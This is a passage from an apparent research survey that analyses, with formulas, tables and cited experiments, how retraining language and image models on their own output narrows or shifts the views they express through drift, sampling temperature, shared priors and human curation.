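The difference is clearest for a corpus with half its texts at 0.2 and half at 0.8. If these were agents in the Hegselmann-Krause model with ε of 0.6 or more, they would all move to the overall average of 0.5 in one step, because each would be within reach of all the others. With a smaller ε, neither group would ever move. The Deffuant-Weisbuch model has the same two outcomes, but agents approach 0.5 gradually, through positions such as 0.35 and 0.65.

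Now suppose that a model copies the corpus perfectly, writes M new texts, and the next model trains only on those. Each new text is at 0.8 with a probability equal to the current share s, and at 0.2 otherwise. By chance, the share in the new corpus will differ a little from s, with a standard deviation of

√(s(1 − s)/M).

If two positions start with equal shares, the share of either one in the first model's sample has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 texts and 0.5 points with 10,000. The next model copies the slightly altered share, and its own sample deviates from there. Nothing pulls the share back towards a half, so the deviations accumulate. After ten generations the standard deviation is about 15.5 points with 100 texts and 1.6 points with 10,000. Eventually a sample will contain only one of the two positions, and the other can't return.

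Seddik and colleagues prove that a position's chance of being the sole survivor equals its starting share. Each of the two equal camps here therefore has a 50% chance, and a camp that started with 70% of the texts would have a 70% chance. Their bounds also imply that one of two equal camps takes at least M generations, on average, to disappear. A standard approximation from population genetics gives about 1.39M, or about 14,000 generations when M is 10,000 texts.

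Both processes can therefore end in complete agreement, but on different views. Averaging produces a consensus at 0.5, which none of the original texts expressed. Copying ends with every text at 0.2 or every text at 0.8, so a model that once reproduced both sides of a dispute now reproduces only one. A measure of spread would fall to zero in both cases.

### How quickly each process narrows views

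The two processes also differ greatly in speed. Chatterjee, Diaconis and colleagues (2019), in *A phase transition for repeated averages*, analyse a group of n numbers in which, at each step, two randomly chosen ones both change to their midpoint. This is the Deffuant-Weisbuch model with μ = 0.5 and no confidence bound. After k meetings, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/(n − 1))ᵏ

times its starting value. Call n/2 meetings a round, so that each agent takes part in one meeting per round on average. For any large n, one round then leaves e^(−1/2), or about 61%, of the variance. One resampling of M texts leaves an expected fraction of 1 − 1/M.

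| Rounds or generations | Averaging, any large n | Copying, M = 100 | Copying, M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | practically none | 37% | 99% |

Resampling would remove variance as fast as averaging only if each generation trained on just two or three texts. Averaging is still faster when each meeting moves opinions only part of the way. Chatterjee and colleagues note that their argument extends to such partial moves, and with μ = 0.1 their formula leaves only about 17% of the variance after ten rounds. A confidence bound does make a difference, because some meetings then change nothing and the variance between separate camps never disappears. Treating a round of meetings as equivalent to a generation of training is also a choice, since nothing in a retraining loop naturally corresponds to a conversation.

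M must count only the texts on the question at hand, which can be few even in an enormous corpus. If only 50 texts discuss a local planning dispute, 82% of the variance remains after ten generations. Seddik and colleagues make the same point about tokens, noting that a corpus divided among many contexts contains few examples of each, so individual contexts can collapse quickly. Republishing one generated text a hundred times doesn't slow the loss of variance, because it adds no independent draws.

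The drift slows if the corpus grows. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe retraining as a random walk in which larger training samples produce smaller steps. In their example, each generation estimates the mean of a bell curve from samples produced by the previous generation. If the sample size doubles every generation, the squared error levels off at twice its value after the first. If the sample size stays constant, the error grows without limit.

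### Drift, and how well it describes trained models

Biologists once considered a similar question, whether inheritance works by averaging or by copying. The old theory of blending inheritance held that offspring are an average of their parents. As Gilestro recounts, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that a rare favourable variant would then be halved at every cross and soon lost. In Mendelian inheritance, a variant passes to the offspring intact or not at all. Its frequency can still change by chance, because each generation is a finite sample of the last. The Wright-Fisher model is the standard mathematical description of this process, in which every member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the old one.

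Researchers applied the idea of genetic drift to learners before current chatbots existed. *Words as alleles* connected models of genetic drift to languages that people pass on by learning, and *Structural Drift* studied chains of learners in which each infers a pattern from the previous one's output. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, extend the comparison to language models, comparing words to genetic variants.

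Riis works out a version in which only part of the corpus changes. In each generation, a fraction α of the corpus gives way to M newly generated tokens, and the rest stays as it was. If a minority form has the share s, then after one generation

expected share = s

variance = α² s(1 − s)/M

probability that the new batch lacks it = (1 − s)ᴹ.

These formulas are for words, but they also apply to whole texts if M is the number of texts and s is the share that express some view. A view found in 1% of texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100, and a 0.004% chance for a batch of 1,000. A missing view is lost permanently if the batch replaces the whole corpus, but it may survive if part of the old corpus is kept.

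In this model, the retained part is a piece of the current corpus, including whatever earlier models contributed, so it is not a supply of human text. Keeping it slows the drift but doesn't pull the shares back to their original values. With α = 0.25 and a batch of 100 texts, an even split changes by about 1.25 percentage points per generation instead of 5, and one side still eventually disappears.

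Riis also ran the loop on books by Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. With full replacement, 53% to 59% of the vocabulary was gone after twelve generations, along with about four fifths of the distinct three-word sequences. Longer patterns are lost more easily because every part has to survive in the right order. A particular argument for a policy would presumably disappear sooner than support for the policy, because many different texts can express that support.

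In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained chains of models on text by earlier ones and tracked how many rare words remained in the corpus. Le predicted this number by replacing each model with random draws from the previous corpus's word counts, with nothing fitted to the results. For trigram models, the prediction was correct to within 0.03 at every generation. A chain that started with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and trained only on its own output kept 20% of its rare words after twelve generations, exactly as predicted.

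Neural networks deviated more from the predictions of drift. OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, kept 75% of its rare words after the first copy, compared with a predicted 78%. After ten generations it still had 59%, compared with a predicted 33%. Each generation started from the original pretrained weights, and Le suggests that these kept supplying words the corpus had lost.

In Gilestro's experiments, two networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. A network that generates images of handwritten digits lost variety faster, going from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations, because it produced its most common outputs disproportionately often. Adding one parameter to the Wright-Fisher model of drift was enough to reproduce either departure. The model is therefore a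 good baseline for copying, but sampling settings and a network's prior tendencies add biases.

These tests used words, digits and abstract items, and none measured opinions. Applying their results to opinions assumes that models learn the stance of a text as they learn any other pattern. The results on contradictory text make this plausible, but training a chain of models on a corpus with two known camps would be a better test.

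### When a model invents the middle

A model that is too simple for its corpus can't copy it accurately. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting one Gaussian, or bell curve, to data with two humps. For the texts at 0.2 and 0.8, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so about 26% of the next generation's texts would lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where the corpus had none.

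This only resembles averaging, because the same curve puts about 32% of the new texts below 0.2 or above 0.8, beyond both of the original camps, and almost 10% fall outside the scale. Bounded confidence can't produce these texts, since an average of existing opinions never lies outside their range. With unlimited samples, the distribution also stops changing after the first generation, because a Gaussian fits the output of another Gaussian perfectly. With finite samples, the variance eventually shrinks towards zero, as Xu and colleagues prove for a simple case, while the mean can drift away from 0.5.

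More flexible models can have a milder form of the problem. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained one on numbers tightly clustered around 1, 2 and 3, and a small fraction of its output fell between the clusters. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 greatly reduced the output between it and the cluster at 2, and more training data also reduced such errors. In a similar test with simple shapes, the share of impossible images grew when the model trained repeatedly on its own output.

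Nearby clusters blend and distant ones hardly do, because the network learns a smooth approximation of a function that should change abruptly between clusters. The approximation leaves some probability in the gap. The pattern resembles a confidence bound, but clusters can blend this way without moving towards each other.

The diffusion result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they choose among separate tokens, but small language models also produce outputs that were not in their training data. In one of Krestnikov's control experiments, the training text contained only correct solutions. A model with 3.5 million parameters still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers, compared with 0.3% for one with 86 million. Nothing indicates that these wrong answers lay between others, so this was leakage of probability rather than averaging.

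Short memory could produce middle views in text more directly. Suppose every essay in a corpus has ten sentences, and half the essays are entirely for a policy and half entirely against it. A model that doesn't carry the stance over from one sentence to the next would choose each sentence's stance independently. It would reproduce the overall proportion of favourable sentences, but about two thirds of its essays would contain four to six of them, and only 0.2% would be entirely on one side. Trigram models can make this error because they use only the previous two words to predict the next. Current language models can take a whole essay into account, so they should be much less prone to it.

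### Four ways to tell averaging from copying

If researchers had a retraining loop with a known starting corpus, they could first look for new intermediate views. The corpus would contain texts at 0.2 and 0.8 and none in between. Averaging with a large enough bound would fill the middle and empty the original camps, while copying would leave the middle empty. Scoring errors can make texts appear moderate, so the same judge should also score the starting corpus. New texts beyond the original camps would point to misfit, as would a middle that appears in the first generation and then stops growing.

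The average stance is informative only if the researchers repeat the experiment several times. Averaging in random pairs keeps it fixed in every run, and simultaneous averaging keeps it fixed for two equal camps. Drift changes it within a run and preserves it only on average across runs. With 100 texts per generation, the average stances of separate runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 after ten generations, with some above 0.5 and others below. If the average moved in the same direction in every run, neither averaging nor drift would explain the shift for this corpus. Selection could, since Yoon and colleagues show that discarding one end of a distribution in every generation steadily moves its mean. A prior tendency of the model could too.

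If drift is narrowing the views, corpus size should matter a great deal, because doubling the number of texts halves the variance lost by resampling. Corpus size should hardly affect averaging, since a round of averaging removes the same proportion of the variance in a group of 1,000 as in a group of 10,000. If views narrow just as fast in larger corpora, that would rule out drift as the main cause. It wouldn't establish averaging, because a network that overproduces its most common outputs also narrows the range of views in its texts at any corpus size.

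Finally, the spacing of the surviving views would help to identify a confidence bound. Bounded confidence leaves camps more than ε apart, and usually about 2ε apart after a uniform start. Under drift, the distance between views doesn't affect which ones survive. Suppose a corpus starts with equal numbers of texts at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. When copying has eliminated all but two of these eleven positions, every pair is equally likely to remain, so the survivors are neighbours in about 18% of runs. With ε = 0.25, bounded confidence would never leave neighbours as separate camps. Researchers would need many runs and a fairly fine scale to detect this difference, since a classifier with five steps can't distinguish views that are 0.1 apart.

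## What do sampling settings and a model's prior tendencies add?

Gilestro added two things to the model of drift: a temperature for networks that lost variety too quickly, and a small pull towards a prior for those that lost it too slowly. A low temperature makes common outputs more common, and a prior is whatever a learner favours before it sees the data. Either can change a language model's distribution of views even if nobody chooses among its texts.

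### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

Sampling settings can alter the model's probabilities before a program draws the next token. A temperature T replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one makes likely tokens more likely, and a higher one evens the probabilities out. Truncation rules out unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, usually between 0.9 and 0.95 according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls to zero. Beam search follows several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one.

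These settings exist because they can improve the prose. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which proposed nucleus sampling, found that unrestricted sampling sometimes picks tokens the model has little basis for. One sample contained an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. Searching for the most probable text instead produces repetition.

Their effect on views is easiest to see when a single token, such as "yes" or "no", decides the view. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers favour a policy and 40% oppose it, and that each new model copies a corpus large enough to make drift negligible. If s is the share in favour, one generation changes the odds to

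s′/(1 − s′) = (s/(1 − s))^(1/T).

At T = 0.8 the power is 1.25, so odds of 1.5 (a 60% share) become 1.66 (62%). The next model learns the 62% share, and sampling from it at the same temperature raises the share again.

| Generation | T = 1 | T = 0.9 | T = 0.8 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 61% | 62% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 60% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

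Truncation at 0.95 would not change this split, since neither token is rare enough to remove. But if 57% were in favour, 40% were against and 3% wanted a third option, the first two views would together exceed the threshold, and the third would disappear in one generation, however many texts the model wrote.

*The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) measured a similar effect on sentence openings with two possible readings, such as "The woman knew the answer", which can stop there or continue with "was wrong". Under ordinary sampling, 27% of completions from GPT-2, a 2019 model, followed the rarer reading. At a temperature of 0.9, 24% did, compared with the 25% predicted by the formula above.

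Most opinions take more than one token to express, so the outcome depends on their wording. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature token by token differs from sharpening the distribution of whole texts. A low temperature favours the most common wording at each step, which may not express the most common view. Suppose the 60% in favour use three different opening words equally often, while the 40% against always open with the same word. At T = 0.8, support falls to 56% after one generation, 44% after three and less than 1% after ten. If the supporters share an opening word and vary their phrasing only afterwards, support rises as in the table.

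### Calibration and feedback

Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation reproduces, on average, the proportions a model has learned. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) based an early theory of retraining on this property in *Data Feedback Loops*. They imagine a set of photos of health workers in which nobody can tell nurses from doctors and two thirds are labelled as nurses. A classifier that always picks the likelier label calls everyone a nurse, so the doctors' share falls once its labels enter the next training set. If the classifier instead draws labels at random in the learned proportions, the nurses' share stays at two thirds on average.

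Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if its models' outputs differ from their training data by at most a small amount δ on the statistic of interest. If each round adds m human examples and k model-written ones, the statistic can never move further from its human level than

((m + k)/m) × δ.

In the one-token example at T = 0.8, each generation shifts a two-way split by at most about 5 percentage points. If models write 80% of the new text, a view's share therefore stays within 25 points of its share in human text. Without human text, there is no such limit.

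In Taori and Hashimoto's language experiment, GPT-2 wrote 80% of each round's new examples. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over thirteen rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded their bound, which they attribute to beam search not being guaranteed to be calibrated. The share of toxic outputs stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, although 23% of the human text was toxic. So sharpening strengthens whatever the model already does most, which doesn't always make the model more extreme.

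Later experiments show how much a small change in settings can matter. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned two small models on their own continuations of Wikipedia articles. The diversity score below falls when a text repeats sequences of words, and human text scores 89.

| Setting | GPT-2, generation 0 | GPT-2, generation 9 | SmolLM2, generation 0 | SmolLM2, generation 9 |
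|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 95 | 100 | 91 | 92 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 92 | 87 | 87 | 47 |
| Top-k, 50 | 85 | 70 | 83 | 57 |
| T = 0.9 | 88 | 25 | 83 | 24 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Text can have a high diversity score and still be poor. After nine generations at T = 1, GPT-2's output had dropped from 90 to 7 on a 100-point scale of similarity to human writing, probably because unlikely tokens had accumulated. A low diversity score also doesn't establish that views have narrowed.

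Sharpening can also arise in training. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examined a loop that used top-p sampling at 0.95 and trained twice on each generated answer. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, fell by 60% in four rounds. Truncation caused part of the drop. The second pass caused the rest, because it fits the model to one particular answer instead of the distribution it came from. With untruncated samples and a single pass, entropy rose slightly.

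Even sampling at a temperature of 1 may not reproduce the mix of views in human text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that the output of OLMo, an open model, was less diverse than its training data. The output matched the data's entropy at a temperature of about 1.9, but even then the distribution of texts differed. Developers therefore can't count on restoring lost views by raising the temperature.

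### Chains of learners and their shared prior

Research on how languages change offers a theory of the second force. In iterated learning, each learner studies data produced by the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what generated them, and produces data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h. After seeing data d, the learner holds the posterior probability

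P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

If every learner samples a hypothesis from the posterior, the distribution of hypotheses along the chain converges to the prior. Suppose one learner's hypothesis is drawn from the prior. The hypothesis and the data it generates then occur together with probability P(d | h)P(h). The next learner samples from P(h | d), which is the distribution of the hypotheses that generate such data, so the new hypothesis also follows the prior. As long as the chain can move between all hypotheses, it approaches this distribution from any starting hypothesis.

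Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that agree on half of all objects, speakers who make errors 5% of the time, and a prior of 60% for the first language. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, the chance that a learner adopts the first is 36% after one step and 50% after two, and levels off at 60%.

The result changes if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis. Half the data fit both languages equally well, and on those data such a learner always picks the first language, whereas a sampler picks it 60% of the time. The first language's long-run share is about 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a slight preference has as much effect as a strong one. The second language survives only because speakers make errors. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, derive a stronger result for language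 models, showing that a chain of such learners settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior.

It isn't obvious which kind of learner a language model is. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret the usual training of neural networks as a search for the most probable hypothesis. But the hypothesis can be a mixture, such as "60% of answers are in favour", so a model that chooses the most probable one can still give answers on both sides. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for telling random from deterministic decisions in language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses iterated learning to measure priors, warns that networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

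### What acts as the prior in a language model

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to learn, including unrelated experience. Pretraining is the largest source of a language model's prior. A model trained on far more text for a policy than against it will need more contrary examples to change its answers. Architecture and training method contribute general preferences, such as a preference for simple patterns. Post-training (fine-tuning and preference training) can add a strong preference for one stance, which may partly explain why the models Röttger and colleagues tested so often concentrated on a single stance.

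The theory assumes that all learners have the same prior. A retraining loop comes closest to meeting this assumption if each generation is a fine-tuned fresh copy of one base model, because the base model's tendencies then act again at each step. If training instead continues from the previous generation's weights, those weights already contain what earlier generations learned. The prior then changes with each generation, and there may be nothing to pull views back toward those of the base model. Pretraining a new model on more recent web text falls somewhere in between, since the architecture may hardly change while the text increasingly includes older models' output.

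Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, started each of ten generations from the same base model. One chain began with ordinary text and another with text from an artificial grammar without irregular forms. A score for how consistently sentence structure follows meaning went from 0.41 to 0.31 in the first chain and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the second. This fits convergence to a shared prior, although any process that degrades text could bring both scores to a similar low level. Lower temperatures made the score peak sooner, in the second generation at T = 0.5 and the fourth at T = 1, so temperature and the prior can act together.

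*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that giving later learners more data can stop the prior from taking over, but the chain still doesn't preserve the original proportions of a mixture. Text on the web comes from models with different tendencies. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change, cites work in which the learners with the strongest biases determined the outcome of a mixed chain.

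### A shift without sampling error

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) simulated the effect of a prior using numbers between 0 and 1, with samples of 100,000 to make drift negligible. They fitted a "pre-trained model" to data from a Beta(3,2) distribution, which has a single hump and a mean of 0.6. They fine-tuned it on data from Beta(2,2), a symmetric hump around 0.5, and then on its own output for ten rounds. In every round they weighted each data point by its probability density under the current model.

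The result can be worked out exactly. A Beta(a,b) density is proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1), so the product of two Beta densities is proportional to another Beta density. The first fine-tuning multiplies the new data's density by the pre-trained model's. Each later round squares the current density, which is the same as sampling at temperature 0.5.

| Stage | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
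|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Beta(2,2) | 0.500 | 0.224 |
| First fine-tuned model | Beta(4,3) | 0.571 | 0.175 |
| After 1 round on its own output | Beta(7,5) | 0.583 | 0.137 |
| After 5 rounds | Beta(97,65) | 0.599 | 0.038 |
| After 10 rounds | Beta(3073,2049) | 0.600 | 0.007 |

Without the weights, the distribution stayed at Beta(2,2). Wang and colleagues describe the weighted version as moving towards the pre-training mean of 0.6. The calculation suggests this is a coincidence, because squaring preserves a distribution's peak and the first fine-tuned model peaks at 0.6. If the weights came from the original pre-trained model in every round, which is roughly like restarting from a base model, the distribution would move towards that model's peak at 0.67 and narrow more slowly, to a standard deviation of 0.077 after ten rounds.

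The simulation shows that views can shift and narrow without sampling error, but its weighting is an assumption. Ordinary training works against that weighting because it makes larger corrections for texts to which the model assigns low probability. Wang and colleagues also report a rightward shift in GPT-2's news articles, but they generated the articles deterministically, so sharpened sampling may have contributed.

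### How each force resembles mutual influence

Sharpening a distribution with a central peak looks much like agents reaching consensus. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of answers are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a single token determines each answer's position. After five generations of sampling at T = 0.8, the shares are 1%, 9%, 79%, 9% and 1%. The average is still 0.5 and the spread has shrunk, but no view has moved towards another.

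A lopsided start would show the difference between random-pair averaging and sharpening. If the shares were 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%, random-pair averaging with a large confidence bound would bring everyone to about 0.31. Sharpening would instead favour 0, the most common position, which would account for 76% of the answers after five generations. Random-pair averaging without a confidence bound also removes the same proportion of the variance in every round on average, whereas sharpening speeds up. In the 60/40 example, sharpening removes 2% of the variance in the first generation and about half of what is left in the tenth.

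A shared prior can make models converge even if they never exchange text. Suppose that two developers run separate loops from the same base model, which favours a policy in 30% of its answers, and that each fine-tuning moves the model nine tenths of the way from 30% to the share in its corpus. One corpus starts with 90% in favour and the other with 10%. After ten generations, the models favour the policy in 51% and 23% of their answers, so the gap has fallen from 80 points to 28. Someone who saw only the outputs could easily conclude that the two models had influenced each other. Repeating both loops from a base model with a different prior would test this, because if the prior caused the convergence, the models would move towards the new prior instead.

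## What does choosing which text to keep do to views?

People and programs also constantly choose which of a model's texts to keep. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset collected the ones that users asked to enlarge. Chatbot users make a similar choice when they regenerate an answer until they like it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out how such choices affect later models.

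### From one choice to the next model

Suppose a model draws K candidate texts independently from its current distribution pₜ, and a chooser keeps one. Each text x has a reward r(x), which measures how much the chooser likes it, and a weight e^r(x). The probability that the chooser keeps a given candidate is its weight divided by the total weight of all K. For example, if one text has weight 1.2 and the other has weight 1, the chooser keeps the first with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

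The next model trains on the kept texts, so its distribution depends on how often a kept text is x. Any of the K places can hold x, each with probability pₜ(x), and x then has to win against the other K − 1 candidates. Adding up the K places gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) H(x)

H(x) = E[K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + total weight of the other candidates)],

where E is the average over random draws of the other candidates. A view's share grows if its factor H is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. The factor can't exceed K, so with two candidates no view can more than double its share in one generation.

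With many candidates, the average weight of the competition hardly varies from one draw to the next, and the update simplifies to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) e^r(x) / (average weight under pₜ).

When the text to keep is chosen from very many candidates, each view's share is multiplied by its weight, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This is called an exponential tilt. Choosing from only K candidates has a weaker effect, roughly (K − 1)/K of the full tilt when preferences are mild. For example, if a view has a 40% share and a weight of 1.2, and all other views have a weight of 1, one generation raises its share to 42.2% with two candidates, 43.3% with four and 44.4% with very many.

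A low sampling temperature also raises some views' shares and lowers others, but it always favours views that are already common, whereas selection can favour a rare one. With many candidates, a view that starts at 1% and has a weight of 1.2 reaches 6% after ten generations and 99% after fifty.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues also found that t generations of tilting give the same distribution as this method with a penalty of strength 1/t. A developer sets the penalty in preference training, but in the loop the equivalent penalty weakens with every generation without anyone choosing it.

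### Left, centre and right

Suppose 30% of a model's answers on some question are on the left, 40% in the centre and 30% on the right. The table shows the shares under three patterns of preference, assuming many candidates and no sampling error. In the first, centre texts have a weight of 1.2 and the others 1. In the second, left and right texts have a weight of 1.2 and centre texts 1. The third is the same as the second, except that right texts have a weight of 1.21.

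| Generation | Centre preferred | Poles preferred equally | Right pole slightly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 |
| 1 | 28 / 44 / 28 | 32 / 36 / 32 | 32 / 36 / 32 |
| 5 | 19 / 62 / 19 | 39 / 21 / 39 | 39 / 21 / 40 |
| 10 | 10 / 80 / 10 | 45 / 10 / 45 | 43 / 9 / 47 |
| 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 30 / 0 / 70 |
| 500 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 2 / 0 / 98 |

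The range of views narrows when choosers prefer texts near the centre. If they prefer texts near the poles, the middle empties and two camps remain, even though no text has changed its position or influenced another. A preference for the poles could arise simply because readers find firm opinions more interesting than balanced ones.

The split in the second column depends on the two poles having exactly equal weights. Each generation multiplies the ratio between the poles' shares by the ratio of their weights. With weights of 1.21 and 1.2, the ratio of weights is 1.0083, and its effect is barely visible after ten generations but decisive after 500. Even equal weights don't move the poles back towards equal shares. If the poles had started with 36% and 24%, they would end at 60% and 40%.

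### Where selection ends without human text

If models train only on kept text, the average weight rises in every generation by an amount that depends on how much the weights vary. Ferbach and colleagues use this to prove that the process continues until only the texts with the highest reward in the original distribution remain, in their original proportions. Choosing text only for its spelling would therefore not change the mix of views, as long as the different sides spelled equally well.

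In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extended the result to choosers whose tastes vary and studied how sensitive the end state is to changes in the rewards. If the original distribution includes texts rewarded almost as well as the best ones, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can produce an end state that shares no text with the old one. In the last column of the table, raising the reward of left texts by 0.01 would lift their weight from 1.2 to about 1.212, and the left would win instead. Mixing human text into the training data can remove this instability.

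The theorem describes only the limit. With such a small edge, the two versions of the example would differ by only a few percentage points after ten generations. Developers are unlikely to train hundreds of generations under constant preferences, so strong preferences are a more realistic danger than tiny ones.

In a small corpus, random drift can also overturn a slight preference, but it will still leave only one camp. Once the centre has gone and the poles are level, the usual approximation from population genetics gives the pole with the weight of 1.21 a 70% chance of winning if 100 texts are kept per generation, and a more than 99.9% chance if 1,000 are.

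### Choosers who disagree

In Zhao and colleagues' model, the reaction to a text combines a shared reward with a random element for individual taste. With many candidates, only a text's average weight matters, and that average can favour divisive texts. Suppose half of all reactions give a text a weight of 2 and half a weight of 0.5, while another text always gets 1. Their average rewards are equal, because the logarithms of 2 and 0.5 cancel, but their average weights are 1.25 and 1. If the two kinds of text start with equal shares of the corpus, the divisive kind makes up 90% of it after ten generations.

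Divisive texts have no advantage when the chooser sees only two candidates. A divisive text then wins two thirds of the time when the chooser likes it and one third of the time when the chooser dislikes it, which averages to half. Divisive texts do have an advantage when there are many candidates, because a text then needs one enthusiastic chooser to win, and mild approval from everyone is rarely enough.

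This model treats the reactions to different candidates as independent, but people's political tastes are more consistent. Someone who likes left texts will usually prefer them every time. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analysed choosers with consistent tastes in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. For each choice, their model uses one reward function with probability q and a conflicting one otherwise. They prove that if the regions favoured by the two functions are distinct enough, both survive without any human text. The regions' shares are close to q and 1 − q when each group of choosers strongly prefers its own region.

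The three-view example shows why. Suppose two equally large groups each give their own pole a weight of 1.4 and everything else a weight of 1. Each pole then has an average weight of 1.2, against 1 for the centre, so ten generations again produce a 45/10/45 split. But this split is stable, because each group makes half the choices however rare its favoured view has become. When that view is rare, the group's choices are spread over fewer texts, so those texts multiply faster.

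If the left group makes a fraction q of the choices and each group gives its own pole a weight of w, the left pole's final share is

(q(w + 1) − 1)/(w − 1),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise one pole takes over completely.

| Left group's share of choices | Left's final share, w = 1.4 | Left's final share, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 80% | 56% |
| 60% | 100% | 62% |
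| 70% | 100% | 74% |

With strong preferences, the final shares roughly match the group sizes. With mild preferences, a small majority gains far more than its share, and a majority above 58% eliminates the other view.

The outcome also depends on whether the groups choose separately. If a single judge scores each text by the average weight that people give it, with w = 1.4 and 55% of people in the left group, left texts score 1.22 and right texts 1.18. The right then eventually disappears, whereas separate choices would have left it with 20%. Training one reward model on everyone's ratings is probably closer to the single judge, while websites where different communities repost different texts are closer to separate groups.

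### When users come to prefer what the model shows them

The results so far assume that tastes stay the same. In Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, users also adapt to the model. The model describes each text by a list of features, such as its topic or tone, and users' preferences by a list w of the same length. A text's reward is the match between the two. After each round, preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

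wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)wₜ + β × (average features of the new model).

Consider two views, A and B, and let d be users' preference for A over B, so that A has e^d times the weight of B. In each generation, d moves a tenth of the way towards A's share minus B's. Suppose that users start indifferent and that 55% of the model's texts express A. If preferences were fixed, the shares would never change. If preferences adapt, users come to like A slightly more because they see it more often, and then they select it more often. A reaches 67% after ten generations and 97% after twenty. If A had started at 45%, B's share would have grown in the same way.

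Wei and colleagues prove that such a system has a separate end state for every text, in which the model produces only that text and users prefer its features. They call reaching one of these states "winner lock-in", and which one the system reaches depends on where it starts. Their proof of lock-in covers only starts close to the end state. For texts with no features in common, it requires the eventual winner to already make up more than seven eighths of the output. The two-view example suggests that a much smaller lead can be enough, but it is a calculation for one simple case.

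### Experiments with pictures and news topics

Both groups tested their theory mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ferbach and colleagues had a model generate 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an airplane, airplanes dominated the model's output within ten rounds.

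Their second test is more relevant to views. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others. In the same way, a quality filter for essays could shift a model's politics without any political criterion, if the judge rated one side's essays slightly clearer.

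Wei and colleagues trained three kinds of model on generated data alone. In each round, they kept half of what each model produced and fine-tuned the model on that half for 1,000 steps.

| Model | Generated per round | Rounds | Final share of the preferred class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-based image model | 10,000 | 20 | over 95% airplanes |
| Diffusion image model | 20,000 | 10 | 58 to 59% airplanes |
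| GPT-2, news texts | 5,000 | 10 | over 90% sports |

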